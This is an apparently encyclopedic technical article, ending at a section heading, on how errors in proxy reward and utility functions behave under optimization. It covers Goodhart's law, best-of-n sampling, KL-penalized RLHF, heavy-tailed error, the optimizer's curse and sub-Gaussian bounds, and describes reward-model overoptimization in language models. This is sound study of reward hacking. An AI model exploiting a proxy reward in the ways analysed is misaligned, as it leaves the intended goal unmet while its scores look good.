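# Error models for misspecified reward and utility functions

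## What an error model of a utility function is

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. People who build a system to make choices for them can seldom write down the function they want it to use, so they write or train an approximation, and the system optimizes that. An error model is a mathematical assumption about how the approximation differs from the intended function. For example, the difference might behave like random noise, stay within a fixed bound, or grow on the worst options. The assumption matters because two approximations with the same average accuracy can lead to very different results once a system searches hard for high scores.

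The worry is older than machine learning. In the early 1970s central banks began to set monetary targets, and each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. That year Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that a statistical pattern will usually break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The conference paper, reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), was about Britain's change of monetary policy in 1971. The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *‘Improving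 ratings’* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's study of audit in British universities.

### True utility, proxy and error

Suppose a firm hires by test score. Let $V$, the true utility, be how well a candidate would do the job, and let $U$, the proxy, be the test score converted to the same scale. The error is the difference $X = U - V$, so that

$$U = V + X.$$

A candidate worth 60 who scores 75 has an error of 15. Positive errors mean that the test overrates someone.

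Learned reward models have the same structure. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a language model's responses, and developers train a second network to predict those preferences, then train the language model on that network's scores. $V$ is how good a response really is, $U$ is the network's score, and $X$ is everything that changes the score without making the response better or worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses this notation and attributes such errors to insufficient data and human biases, among other causes. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes $U = V + X$ as $M = G + \xi$, for measure, goal and discrepancy.

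The equation holds for any $U$ and $V$, because $X$ is defined as their difference. The assumptions are the further claims about $X$, such as that it is independent of $V$. These claims also depend on the scale of $U$. A procedure that only picks the top scorer chooses the same option whether it uses $U$ or $e^U$, but the errors of $e^U$ have a very different distribution.

Checking any of this is difficult because nobody can observe $V$. Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the distribution of the error can't be known either, because no one can express the true goal mathematically. That seems right when the goal is everything people care about. On narrower tasks, researchers can replace $V$ with something they can check. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use the correctness of answers to mathematics, coding and other problems.

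### The reference distribution

For any one candidate, $X$ is a fixed number. It has a distribution only once someone specifies how candidates are drawn. The same test might have small errors among people who have never seen it and large errors among people who have practiced it for months. El-Mhamdi and Hoang therefore put a probability distribution over the options before they define any correlation between proxy and goal. This is the reference distribution, the distribution of options before optimization. For a language model, it is usually the output distribution of the reference policy, which is the model before it was optimized against $U$.

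A small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the dependence concrete. A generator has three possible outputs, and the proxy mixes true acceptability with a spurious score:

| Output | Reference probability | $V$ | $U$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| $z_2$ | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| $z_3$ | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

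Under these probabilities, the correlation between $U$ and $V$ is 0.88, high enough that most people would call the proxy good. If the three outputs were equally likely, the correlation would be exactly zero, even though only the reference distribution would have changed. The output with the highest proxy score is the worst one, and a test on typical outputs would rarely include it.

### Four models of optimization

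Optimization, in this setting, is any procedure that moves probability toward options with high $U$. The literature works with four idealized versions.

The simplest model of optimization keeps every option with $U$ above a threshold $t$ and picks among them at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. A firm does this if it rejects every applicant who scores under 80 and draws lots among the rest. Raising $t$ means optimizing harder. The model is convenient because the expected $V$ of the chosen option is just the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > t]$.

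Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ options from the reference distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With language models, this takes more samples but no further training. At $n = 64$, the winner comes from the top 1% of the reference distribution by proxy score nearly half the time. Gui and colleagues point out that a defect confined to that 1% can therefore dominate what users receive while barely changing any average measure of accuracy.

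RLHF usually works differently. Training rewards high $U$ but charges for moving away from the reference policy, and the charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $P$ and a reference distribution $Q$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree. In the example above, a policy that always produced $z_1$ would have a divergence of $\ln(1/0.49) \approx 0.71$ nats from the reference, and one that always produced $z_3$ would have $\ln(1/0.02) \approx 3.91$. Rarer options cost more, though only logarithmically: always producing a one-in-a-million option costs 13.8 nats.

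The penalized objective is to choose the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the reference policy with each option's probability multiplied by an exponential in its score and then rescaled:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{U(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{U/\beta}\right].$$

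Solving this formula for $U$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Divergence is never negative, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$, provided $Z$ is finite. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization. Some treatments cap the divergence at a fixed value instead of penalizing it. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that this leads to the same exponential form.

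Full maximization takes the option with the highest $U$, however improbable that option is under the reference distribution. If there are finitely many options and the reference distribution gives each one positive probability, the other three procedures approach full maximization as $t$ rises toward the top score, as $n$ grows, or as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

Best-of-$n$ and the KL penalty are closely related. Both only reweight the reference distribution, so neither can produce an option to which that distribution gives no probability. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) makes this point about image generators. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference distribution is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 1.84 nats for $n = 16$ and 5.91 for $n = 1000$. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) place both methods in one family. A procedure that picks among $n$ candidates at random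 with weights $e^{U/\lambda}$ becomes best-of-$n$ as $\lambda$ goes to zero.

Applied to the three outputs, the four models give these values:

| Procedure | Setting | Divergence (nats) | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | | 0 | 0.74 |
| Threshold | $U > 0.60$ | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Threshold | $U > 0.63$ | 3.91 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n = 4$ | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-$n$ | $n = 100$ | 3.10 | 0.47 |
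| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.02$ | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| KL penalty | $\beta = 0.005$ | 2.30 | 0.55 |
| Full maximization | | 3.91 | 0.40 |

With the threshold, best-of-$n$ and the KL penalty, mild optimization of the proxy raises true utility, but strong optimization leaves it lower than no optimization would. With best-of-$n$, true utility peaks at $n = 4$ and is below its starting level at $n = 19$. This decline in true utility as the proxy is optimized further is called overoptimization.

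### Light and heavy tails

Since hard optimization selects from the extremes, the shape of the error distribution far from its center matters more than its variance. The tail function $\bar F(x)$ is the probability that a variable exceeds $x$. A distribution is light-tailed if $\bar F(x)$ falls at least as fast as some exponential $e^{-cx}$ with $c > 0$. It is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(x)$ falls more slowly than every exponential, which Kwa and colleagues write as

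$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{cx} \bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } c > 0.$$

An error with $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$ is light-tailed, and one with the power law $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$ is heavy-tailed. The exponential error exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws, and the power-law error does so once in 1,000. The gap is much wider above 20, which the exponential error exceeds about once in 485 million draws and the power-law error once in 8,000. The normal distribution has an even lighter tail than the exponential.

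A language model with a finite context window has finitely many possible outputs, so its errors have a largest value and cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues count an error as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Hsu and colleagues use the term differently. They scale proxy scores to run from 0 to 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score close to 1. Their usage describes $U$, whereas the definition above concerns how slowly the probability of extreme values falls.

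### What can happen to true utility

As optimization increases, expected $V$ can end up in one of four places.

It can reach its maximum. Gui and colleagues prove this for best-of-$n$ when $V$ has an upper limit and the error is normal and independent of $V$.

Expected true utility can level off below its maximum as the selection threshold rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider a case where $V$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $X$ is exponential with mean $1/\lambda$. An option of true utility $v$ passes a threshold $t \ge 1$ with probability $e^{-\lambda(t - v)} = e^{-\lambda t} e^{\lambda v}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda t}$ is the same for all options and cancels, so the survivors are the original options reweighted by $e^{\lambda v}$. Raising $t$ further therefore doesn't change expected $V$. It levels off at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the average error is 1,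 which is only slightly better than the 0.50 expected from a random choice.

True utility $V$ can rise and then return to its starting level as optimization for the proxy score increases. Suppose the error follows the power law $x^{-3}$ and the threshold is 100. An option with $V = 1$ needs an error of at least 99 to pass and an option with $V = 0$ needs at least 100, so the better option is only about 3% more likely to pass. At higher thresholds this advantage shrinks toward zero, and a high score carries almost no information about $V$. Kwa and colleagues named this case catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy score grows without limit while true utility falls back to its level before optimization. The name slightly overstates the result, because $V$ loses all its gains but does not end up below its starting level.

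Expected $V$ can also fall below that level, but only if the error depends on $V$. Gui and colleagues show that if errors are normal but have the largest variance at one value of $V$, best-of-$n$ converges on options with that value, even if it is the worst available. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which expected $V$ falls without limit although the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of $V$.

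All of these are limits, and a real optimizer stops short of them. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with a heavy-tailed error close to normal (Student's $t$ with 30 degrees of freedom), expected $V$ was still rising at $n = 512$, although in theory it must eventually come back down.

Papers name these outcomes differently. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) define their terms mainly by where $V$ ends up. Goodhart's law is benign if $V$ reaches its maximum even though the correlation between $U$ and $V$ among the top scorers goes to zero, weak if expected $V$ stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if expected $V$ goes to its minimum. If $V$ reaches its maximum and the correlation stays positive, they say there is no Goodhart effect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead define the law as weak when the correlation among top scorers is near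 zero and strong when the correlation is negative. They add an "infinite" form, in which expected $V$ falls without limit.

| Where $V$ ends up | Example | Majka and El-Mhamdi | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its maximum | normal $V$, smaller normal error | benign | weak |
| A plateau | uniform $V$, exponential error | weak | weak |
| Its starting level | uniform $V$, power-law error | weak | strong |
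| Below its start, without limit | heavier error tail for worse options | strong | infinite |

Different papers call the result in the third row weak, strong or catastrophic. Maier and colleagues add to the confusion by using "strong" for any case in which the correlation turns negative and expected $V$ declines. Describing what happens to $V$ is safer than relying on these labels.

### Which Goodhart effects an additive error can express

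*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) expands Garrabrant's 2017 list of the ways a proxy can fail and sorts them by mechanism into four types. An additive error with a fixed reference distribution describes two of these types well.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy $U$ is the true utility $V$ plus independent noise $X$, so $U = V + X$. Selecting for a high score also selects for a high error, and this happens with any inexact proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant's formula uses normal noise, which makes the effect look mild. Independent heavy-tailed noise is also regressional Goodhart, but with it, selection eventually produces no gain in $V$.

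Extremal Goodhart occurs when high scores lie in a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. An additive error can describe this, but only if $X$ depends on the option, taking one form below some score and another above it. The output $z_3$ is an example, as are most proxies that leave out part of what matters.

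Causal Goodhart arises when the optimizer's own action breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises the grades instead of teaching. The equation still holds for each outcome, but the distribution of $X$ measured before the action no longer applies. Treating whole policies as the options, and defining $V$ as the value of what happens after deployment, sometimes fixes this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang did so in a toy simulation of a recommender system whose suggestions shift its user's tastes. They drew 100,000 algorithms at random and scored each with a proxy that underestimated how addictive the content was. The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest true value in the sample was 56,539.

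Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with goals of their own. In the standard story, which may be apocryphal, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. The repair does not work here because choosing a proxy changes its errors. If a firm announces its hiring test in advance, applicants will prepare for it, and the firm cannot estimate the resulting errors from people who took the test before anything depended on the score. The firm would need a model of how applicants behave as well as a distribution for $X$.

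## Gaussian error

In the simplest error model, $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian). Under this model, the same fraction of a gain in the proxy is real on average, however large the gain.

### What a given score is worth

Let $V$ and $X$ have mean zero and variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$. Because they are independent, the variance of $U$ is the sum of the two. Define

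$$k = \frac{\operatorname{Var} V}{\operatorname{Var} U} = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}$$

and consider the remainder $R = V - kU$. Its covariance with $U$ is $\operatorname{Var} V - k \operatorname{Var} U = 0$. $R$ and $U$ are jointly normal, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so learning $U$ does not change the expected value of $R$, which is zero. Therefore

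$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = k u.$$

The other $(1-k)u$ is expected error. The values of $V$ for individual options scatter around the line $ku$ with variance $(1-k)\sigma_V^2$, which is the same at every score. If $V$ has mean $m$ instead of zero, its expected value at score $u$ becomes $m + k(u - m)$.

Suppose that job candidates are worth 50 on average, and that both their true values and the test's errors have a standard deviation of 10, so $k = 0.5$. Candidates who score 75 are worth 62.5 on average, and candidates who score 25 are worth 37.5. If the high scorers took a second test with independent errors, they would average 62.5 on it. This drop, called regression to the mean, would happen even though their ability hadn't changed, because lucky errors had raised their first scores.

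The fraction $k$ also equals the square of the correlation $\rho$ between $U$ and $V$. The actual gain is therefore 81% of the gain the proxy indicates when the correlation is 0.9, and only 25% when it is 0.5.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same formula to model regressional Goodhart. It interprets the formula as optimization splitting between the goal and the noise in proportion to their variances. It also proves that the formula holds approximately for non-Gaussian errors, provided that $V$ is normal and the errors stay within a narrow band, so for small errors the shape of $V$ matters more than the shape of $X$.

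### Best-of-100

Suppose both variances are 1 and we choose the option with the highest proxy score $U$ out of 100 random draws. The expected maximum of 100 independent standard normal variables is about 2.51, and $U$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt 2$, so the chosen option's expected score is $2.51 \times \sqrt 2 \approx 3.55$. Half of that, about 1.77, is true utility, and the other half is overestimate.

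Someone who could observe $V$ directly would pick the best of the 100 and get 2.51. The proxy therefore achieves 71% of the possible gain, even though only 50% of its own score is real. In general, if $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ standard normals, the expected true utility of the winner is

$$k\,\sigma_U\, e_n = \rho\, \sigma_V\, e_n.$$

A rough count shows how $e_n$ grows. For large $t$, a standard normal variable exceeds $t$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that changes slowly. Among $n$ draws, about $n e^{-t^2/2}$ exceed $t$. The maximum lies near the point where this number is one, which is $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The approximation is somewhat high at any practical $n$, but it gets the rate of growth right:

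| $n$ | $e_n$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ | Expected $U$ | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

Going from 100 samples to 10,000 adds 0.95 to expected true utility, and the next hundredfold increase adds 0.72. More optimization always helps under this model, but similar gains soon require many more samples.

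With a KL penalty, $V$'s share of the gain is again $k$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{U/\beta}$ moves its mean without changing its shape, so expected $V$ becomes $\sigma_V^2/\beta$ and expected $X$ becomes $\sigma_X^2/\beta$. The divergence $D$ is $\sigma_U^2 / (2\beta^2)$, which makes expected $U$ equal to $\sigma_U \sqrt{2D}$. If $V$ and $X$ each have variance 1, a policy 4 nats from the reference has an expected $U$ of 4 and an expected $V$ of 2. Gao and colleagues found that the proxy scores of language models rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$ under both best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning, although a straight line fit the best-of-$n$ scores poorly.

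### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the effect behind the 1.77 overestimate in the best-of-100 example the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe an executive who is skeptical of an investment her analysts recommend, even though their analysis seems fair and unbiased and predicts a large gain. They show that her skepticism is justified, because people who rank options by estimated value and take the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

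If the errors are unbiased, whether or not they are normally distributed, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the true value of the option chosen because of it. With the true values fixed, the highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option. That option's estimate equals its true value on average, and its true value is at least as high as that of whichever option is chosen. The highest estimate is strictly higher on average than the chosen option's true value whenever errors sometimes change which option is chosen.

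When several options are all worth exactly zero and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is about 0.85 with three options and about 2 with thirty. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction, quotes these figures from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence.

When the options differ in true value, the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with equally spaced true values, but an error in their program made the disappointment appear to shrink much too quickly. They published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007):

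| Gap between neighboring true values | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Figure in the 2006 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The curse is mainly a problem with the forecast, and it can occur even when the choice is right. With a gap of 1, the procedure picks the best option nearly three times out of four but still overstates the chosen option's value by about half a standard deviation. With a gap of zero, the overstatement is largest, yet no choice can be wrong because the options are equally good.

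Only the part of the error that differs between options affects which one is selected. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, best-of-$n$ on that prompt picks the same response as it would without that error. Someone who treats all of the error as independent across options will therefore correct too much.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The analyst first assigns a prior distribution to the true values, then describes how accurate the estimates are, and finally ranks the options by their expected true value given the estimates. When everything is normal, the corrected estimate for option $i$ is

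$$\hat v_i = k_i\, u_i + (1 - k_i)\, m_i, \qquad k_i = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma_{X,i}/\sigma_{V,i})^2},$$

where $m_i$ is the prior mean. This is the regression formula again, with a separate $k$ for each option. Each estimate shrinks toward what the analyst expected before doing the analysis, and noisier estimates shrink more.

Although the raw estimates are unbiased given the true values, the decision maker doesn't know those values. The correction works because it produces estimates that are unbiased given the raw estimates, which the decision maker does know. Since the choice depends only on the raw estimates, picking the highest corrected value introduces no new bias. In the best-of-100 example, the correction shrinks the winner's score from about 3.55 to 1.77, which is the winner's average true value.

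All of this requires the right $k$. If an analyst uses 0.8 where the true fraction is 0.5, the winner's corrected estimate is still too high by about 1.06. An analyst who knows the error variance can subtract it from the variance of the scores to estimate the spread of true values. Hierarchical Bayesian models do this more carefully. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by an author of a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, notes that both papers used such models. But the error variance of a learned reward function is hard to determine.

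### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all options have the same prior mean and the same error variance, the corrected estimate is an increasing function of the raw one, so the correction doesn't change their ranking. In best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model whose errors are equally large everywhere, the correction therefore gives a better forecast of the selected output's true value but doesn't change which output is selected.

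Under a KL penalty, even uniform shrinkage changes the policy. Replacing $U$ with $kU$ in the objective gives the same policy as keeping $U$ and raising the penalty from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$. With $k = 0.5$, this effectively doubles the penalty, so the corrected policy favors the same outputs as before, but less strongly.

The ranking can change when some estimates are noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator that compares 30 programs by lives saved per million dollars. True effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100. Half of the programs were "grounded", with an error standard deviation of 50. The other half were "speculative", with an error standard deviation of 200, and were no better on average.

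Ranking by raw estimates picked a speculative program 93% of the time, and about 70% of all choices were wrong. An evaluator who ignored the speculative programs would have saved nearly twice as many lives. The formula $\rho \sigma_V e_n$ explains the factor of two, since $\rho$ is 0.89 for the grounded programs and 0.45 for the speculative ones.

The shrinkage factors are 0.8 for grounded programs and 0.2 for speculative ones, so a speculative program needs four times the raw estimate to rank equally. A grounded estimate of 100 lives becomes 80, while a speculative estimate of 300 becomes 60. titotal found that, with this correction, the evaluator chose grounded programs 90% of the time, made the right choice about 75% of the time, and saved more lives on average than with any uncorrected strategy.

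The discount depends on the ratio of the spread of the errors to the spread of the true values, so a noisier class of options does not always deserve a larger discount. If both spreads double, the discount is unchanged. The correction is hard to apply because evaluators observe neither spread directly. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, makes no explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, but it multiplies the measured income effect of deworming programs by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. If one reads that number as shrinkage toward zero under the normal model, it implies errors about 2.6 times as spread out as the true effects. titotal argues that adding a full correction on top would count part of the same problem twice.

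### Correlation among the top scorers

A natural way to check a proxy under optimization is to see whether it still correlates with the goal among the options that it ranks highest. For normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation goes to zero, but "extremely slowly". If $V$ has variance 1, the error has variance $\varepsilon^2$, and selection keeps the top fraction $\alpha$ of options by proxy score, then for small $\alpha$ the correlation is approximately

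$$\rho_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon\, z_\alpha},$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations by which the lowest surviving score exceeds the average score. The decline is slow because $z_\alpha$ grows slowly: it is 2.3 for the top 1% and still only 3.7 for the top 1 in 10,000.

By one rule of thumb, the proxy is safe to use while $\alpha$ is larger than about $e^{-1/(2\varepsilon^2)}$. This threshold is the top 12% for a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.9, and the top one in 50 billion for a proxy with a correlation of 0.99.

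The rule is stricter than it needs to be if the only concern is true utility. These are the exact values when both variances are 1:

| Options kept | Correlation of $U$ and $V$ among them | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 1.88 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.22 | 2.80 |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.19 | 3.50 |

Mild selection already causes most of the drop in correlation. Expected $V$ keeps rising without limit as selection gets stronger, because it equals $k$ times the expected score of the survivors. This holds however large the error variance is.

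A proxy can stop correlating with the goal and still be worth optimizing. The correlation falls because the selected scores become nearly identical. Proxy scores have a standard deviation of 0.44 among the top 1% and 0.27 among the top millionth, while true utility still scatters around the regression line with a standard deviation of 0.71, as it does at every score. The remaining differences in $U$ are too small to explain much of that scatter, but each extra point of $U$ still raises expected $V$ by the same amount. A low correlation among top scorers is therefore weak evidence that optimization has gone too far. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the result to normal errors that correlate with $V$.

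### How far to trust the normal model

The model is appealing largely because it is convenient. One number, $k$, determines the forecast, the size of the overestimate and the effect of every optimization procedure considered so far. Sums of independent normal errors are also normal, so if a proxy has several such sources of error, only their total variance matters. This also makes the benefit of combining proxies easy to calculate. Averaging four proxies with independent errors of variance 1 reduces the error variance to 0.25, which raises $k$ from 0.5 to 0.8 and the expected true utility of best-of-100 selection from 1.77 to 2.24.

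A stronger argument for assuming Gaussian error comes from the central limit theorem. If an error is the sum of many independent contributions, none of which dominates, its distribution is approximately normal. Errors in a test score or a reward model plausibly have many small causes, and models of human choice often assume normal noise for a similar reason.

The central limit theorem justifies a normal approximation near the center of the error distribution, but optimization samples the tail. Suppose that an error is the sum of 100 independent exponential contributions, shifted to have mean zero. It exceeds two standard deviations 2.8% of the time, close to the 2.3% of a normal variable. But it exceeds five standard deviations about once in 170,000 draws, whereas a normal variable does so once in 3.5 million. The normal approximation understates that probability by a factor of 20, even though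 every contribution is light-tailed. If one contribution has a power-law tail, the sum has one too, and far enough out the approximation fails completely. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly note that averaging proxies makes the typical error smaller but leaves the average as heavy-tailed as its heaviest-tailed component.

This matters more when the system optimizes harder. In the example with equal variances, the winner of best-of-100 has an expected error of 1.8 standard deviations, where a normal approximation is usually reasonable. Under a KL penalty, the expected error at a divergence of $D$ nats from the reference policy is $\sqrt{D}$ standard deviations, so at 25 nats the outcome depends on the shape of the error distribution five standard deviations out. A sample of a few thousand ordinary outputs would probably contain no errors that large.

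The model also assumes that $V$ is normal, so a long enough search will always find a better option. If true utility has a maximum, the fraction $k$ cannot stay fixed at high scores, because once $V$ is near that maximum, almost all further gains in $U$ are error.

Gao and colleagues also found direct evidence against the full model. They trained proxy reward models on labels from a larger reward model that stood in for human judgment, then optimized language models against the proxies. With independent normal error, the larger model's score should have kept rising with the proxy score, but it rose and then fell. They conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved. They mostly suspect extremal Goodhart, because the optimized responses are unlike the ones the proxies were trained on. In their account, regressional error explains why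 the larger model's score rises more slowly than the proxy score from the start, but not why it later falls.

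## Sub-Gaussian error and the bounds it gives

The normal model fixes the whole shape of the error distribution, which no one can check in full. A weaker assumption is that the error is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large errors are no more common than under some normal distribution. This limits how far a proxy can overrate the outputs of an optimized policy, even if the error depends on true utility. It does not ensure that optimization improves those outputs, because the known guarantees of improvement also require the error to be independent of true utility.

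### The definition

The moment generating function of $X$ is $\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$, viewed as a function of $\lambda$. An error with mean zero under the reference distribution is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda X}\right] \le e^{\lambda^2 \sigma^2 / 2} \quad \text{for every real } \lambda.$$

The right-hand side is the moment generating function of a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, so normal errors satisfy the definition with equality. If the error has a nonzero mean, the definition applies to $X$ minus that mean.

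This limits the tail of $X$. Whenever $X$ exceeds $t$, $e^{\lambda X}$ exceeds $e^{\lambda t}$, so the probability that $X$ exceeds $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda t + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$ for any positive $\lambda$. Choosing $\lambda = t/\sigma^2$ gives the bound $e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* treats this as the $\theta = 2$ case of a family of tails that fall like $e^{-(t/K)^\theta}$. Exponential tails have $\theta = 1$, and smaller values of $\theta$ give heavy tails.

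Every bounded error is sub-Gaussian. Suppose $X$ has mean zero and lies in an interval of width $M$. The second derivative of $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ with respect to $\lambda$ is the variance of $X$ after reweighting the reference distribution by $e^{\lambda X}$. That variance is at most $M^2/4$, the variance of a distribution with half its probability at each end of the interval. Since $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$ and its first derivative are zero at $\lambda = 0$, integrating twice gives $\ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}] \le \lambda^2 M^2/8$, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with $\sigma = M/2$.

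The parameter $\sigma$ can be much larger than the standard deviation. If a reward model overrates one response in a thousand by 10 points and makes no other errors, the standard deviation of its error is 0.32, but the smallest valid $\sigma$ is about 2.7, more than eight times as large.

### The square-root bound

The KL-penalized objective has a maximum of $\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{U/\beta}]$, and the calculation behind this works for any function in place of $U$. Putting in the error $X$, and writing $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, gives an inequality for every policy $\pi$ at divergence $D$ from the reference policy:

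$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le D + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda X}\right].$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, named after two mathematicians. If $X$ has mean zero and is sub-Gaussian, the last term is at most $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le \frac{D}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda \sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{2D}/\sigma$, which gives

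$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] \le \sigma\sqrt{2D}.$$

At 2 nats from the reference, a proxy can overrate a policy's outputs by at most $2\sigma$ on average, and at 8 nats by at most $4\sigma$. The derivation does not use $V$, so the bound holds even if $V$ and $X$ are dependent. It also holds whatever method produced the policy. If the error has a nonzero mean under the reference distribution, the bound applies to the increase over that mean.

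No smaller bound holds for all sub-Gaussian errors, because when the error is normal, a policy that reweights the reference distribution by $e^{\lambda X}$ has an expected error of exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$.

### Best-of-100 again

For best-of-$n$, the bound requires only $\sigma$ and $n$. If proxy scores have no ties, the percentile $u$ of a random draw is uniform between 0 and 1, while the percentile of the best of $n$ draws has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence between these two distributions is the limit given earlier,

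$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

and ties can only lower it. For $n = 100$ this is $\ln 100 - 0.99 \approx 3.62$ nats, so the expected overestimate is at most $2.69\sigma$.

The exact value for normal errors depends on how much $V$ varies. When $V$ and $X$ both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the exact overestimate is $1.77\sigma$, so the bound is about 1.5 times too high. The bound allows for the possibility that the whole divergence goes into selecting for error, whereas in this example half of it goes into selecting for true utility. If all the options are equally good, only the error affects the choice, and the bound is much closer:

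| $n$ | Largest divergence (nats) | Bound on expected $X$ | Exact, $V$ and $X$ equally variable | Exact, $V$ constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | $1.67\sigma$ | $1.09\sigma$ | $1.54\sigma$ |
| 100 | 3.62 | $2.69\sigma$ | $1.77\sigma$ | $2.51\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | $4.05\sigma$ | $2.72\sigma$ | $3.85\sigma$ |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | $5.06\sigma$ | $3.44\sigma$ | $4.86\sigma$ |

### From data analysis to language models

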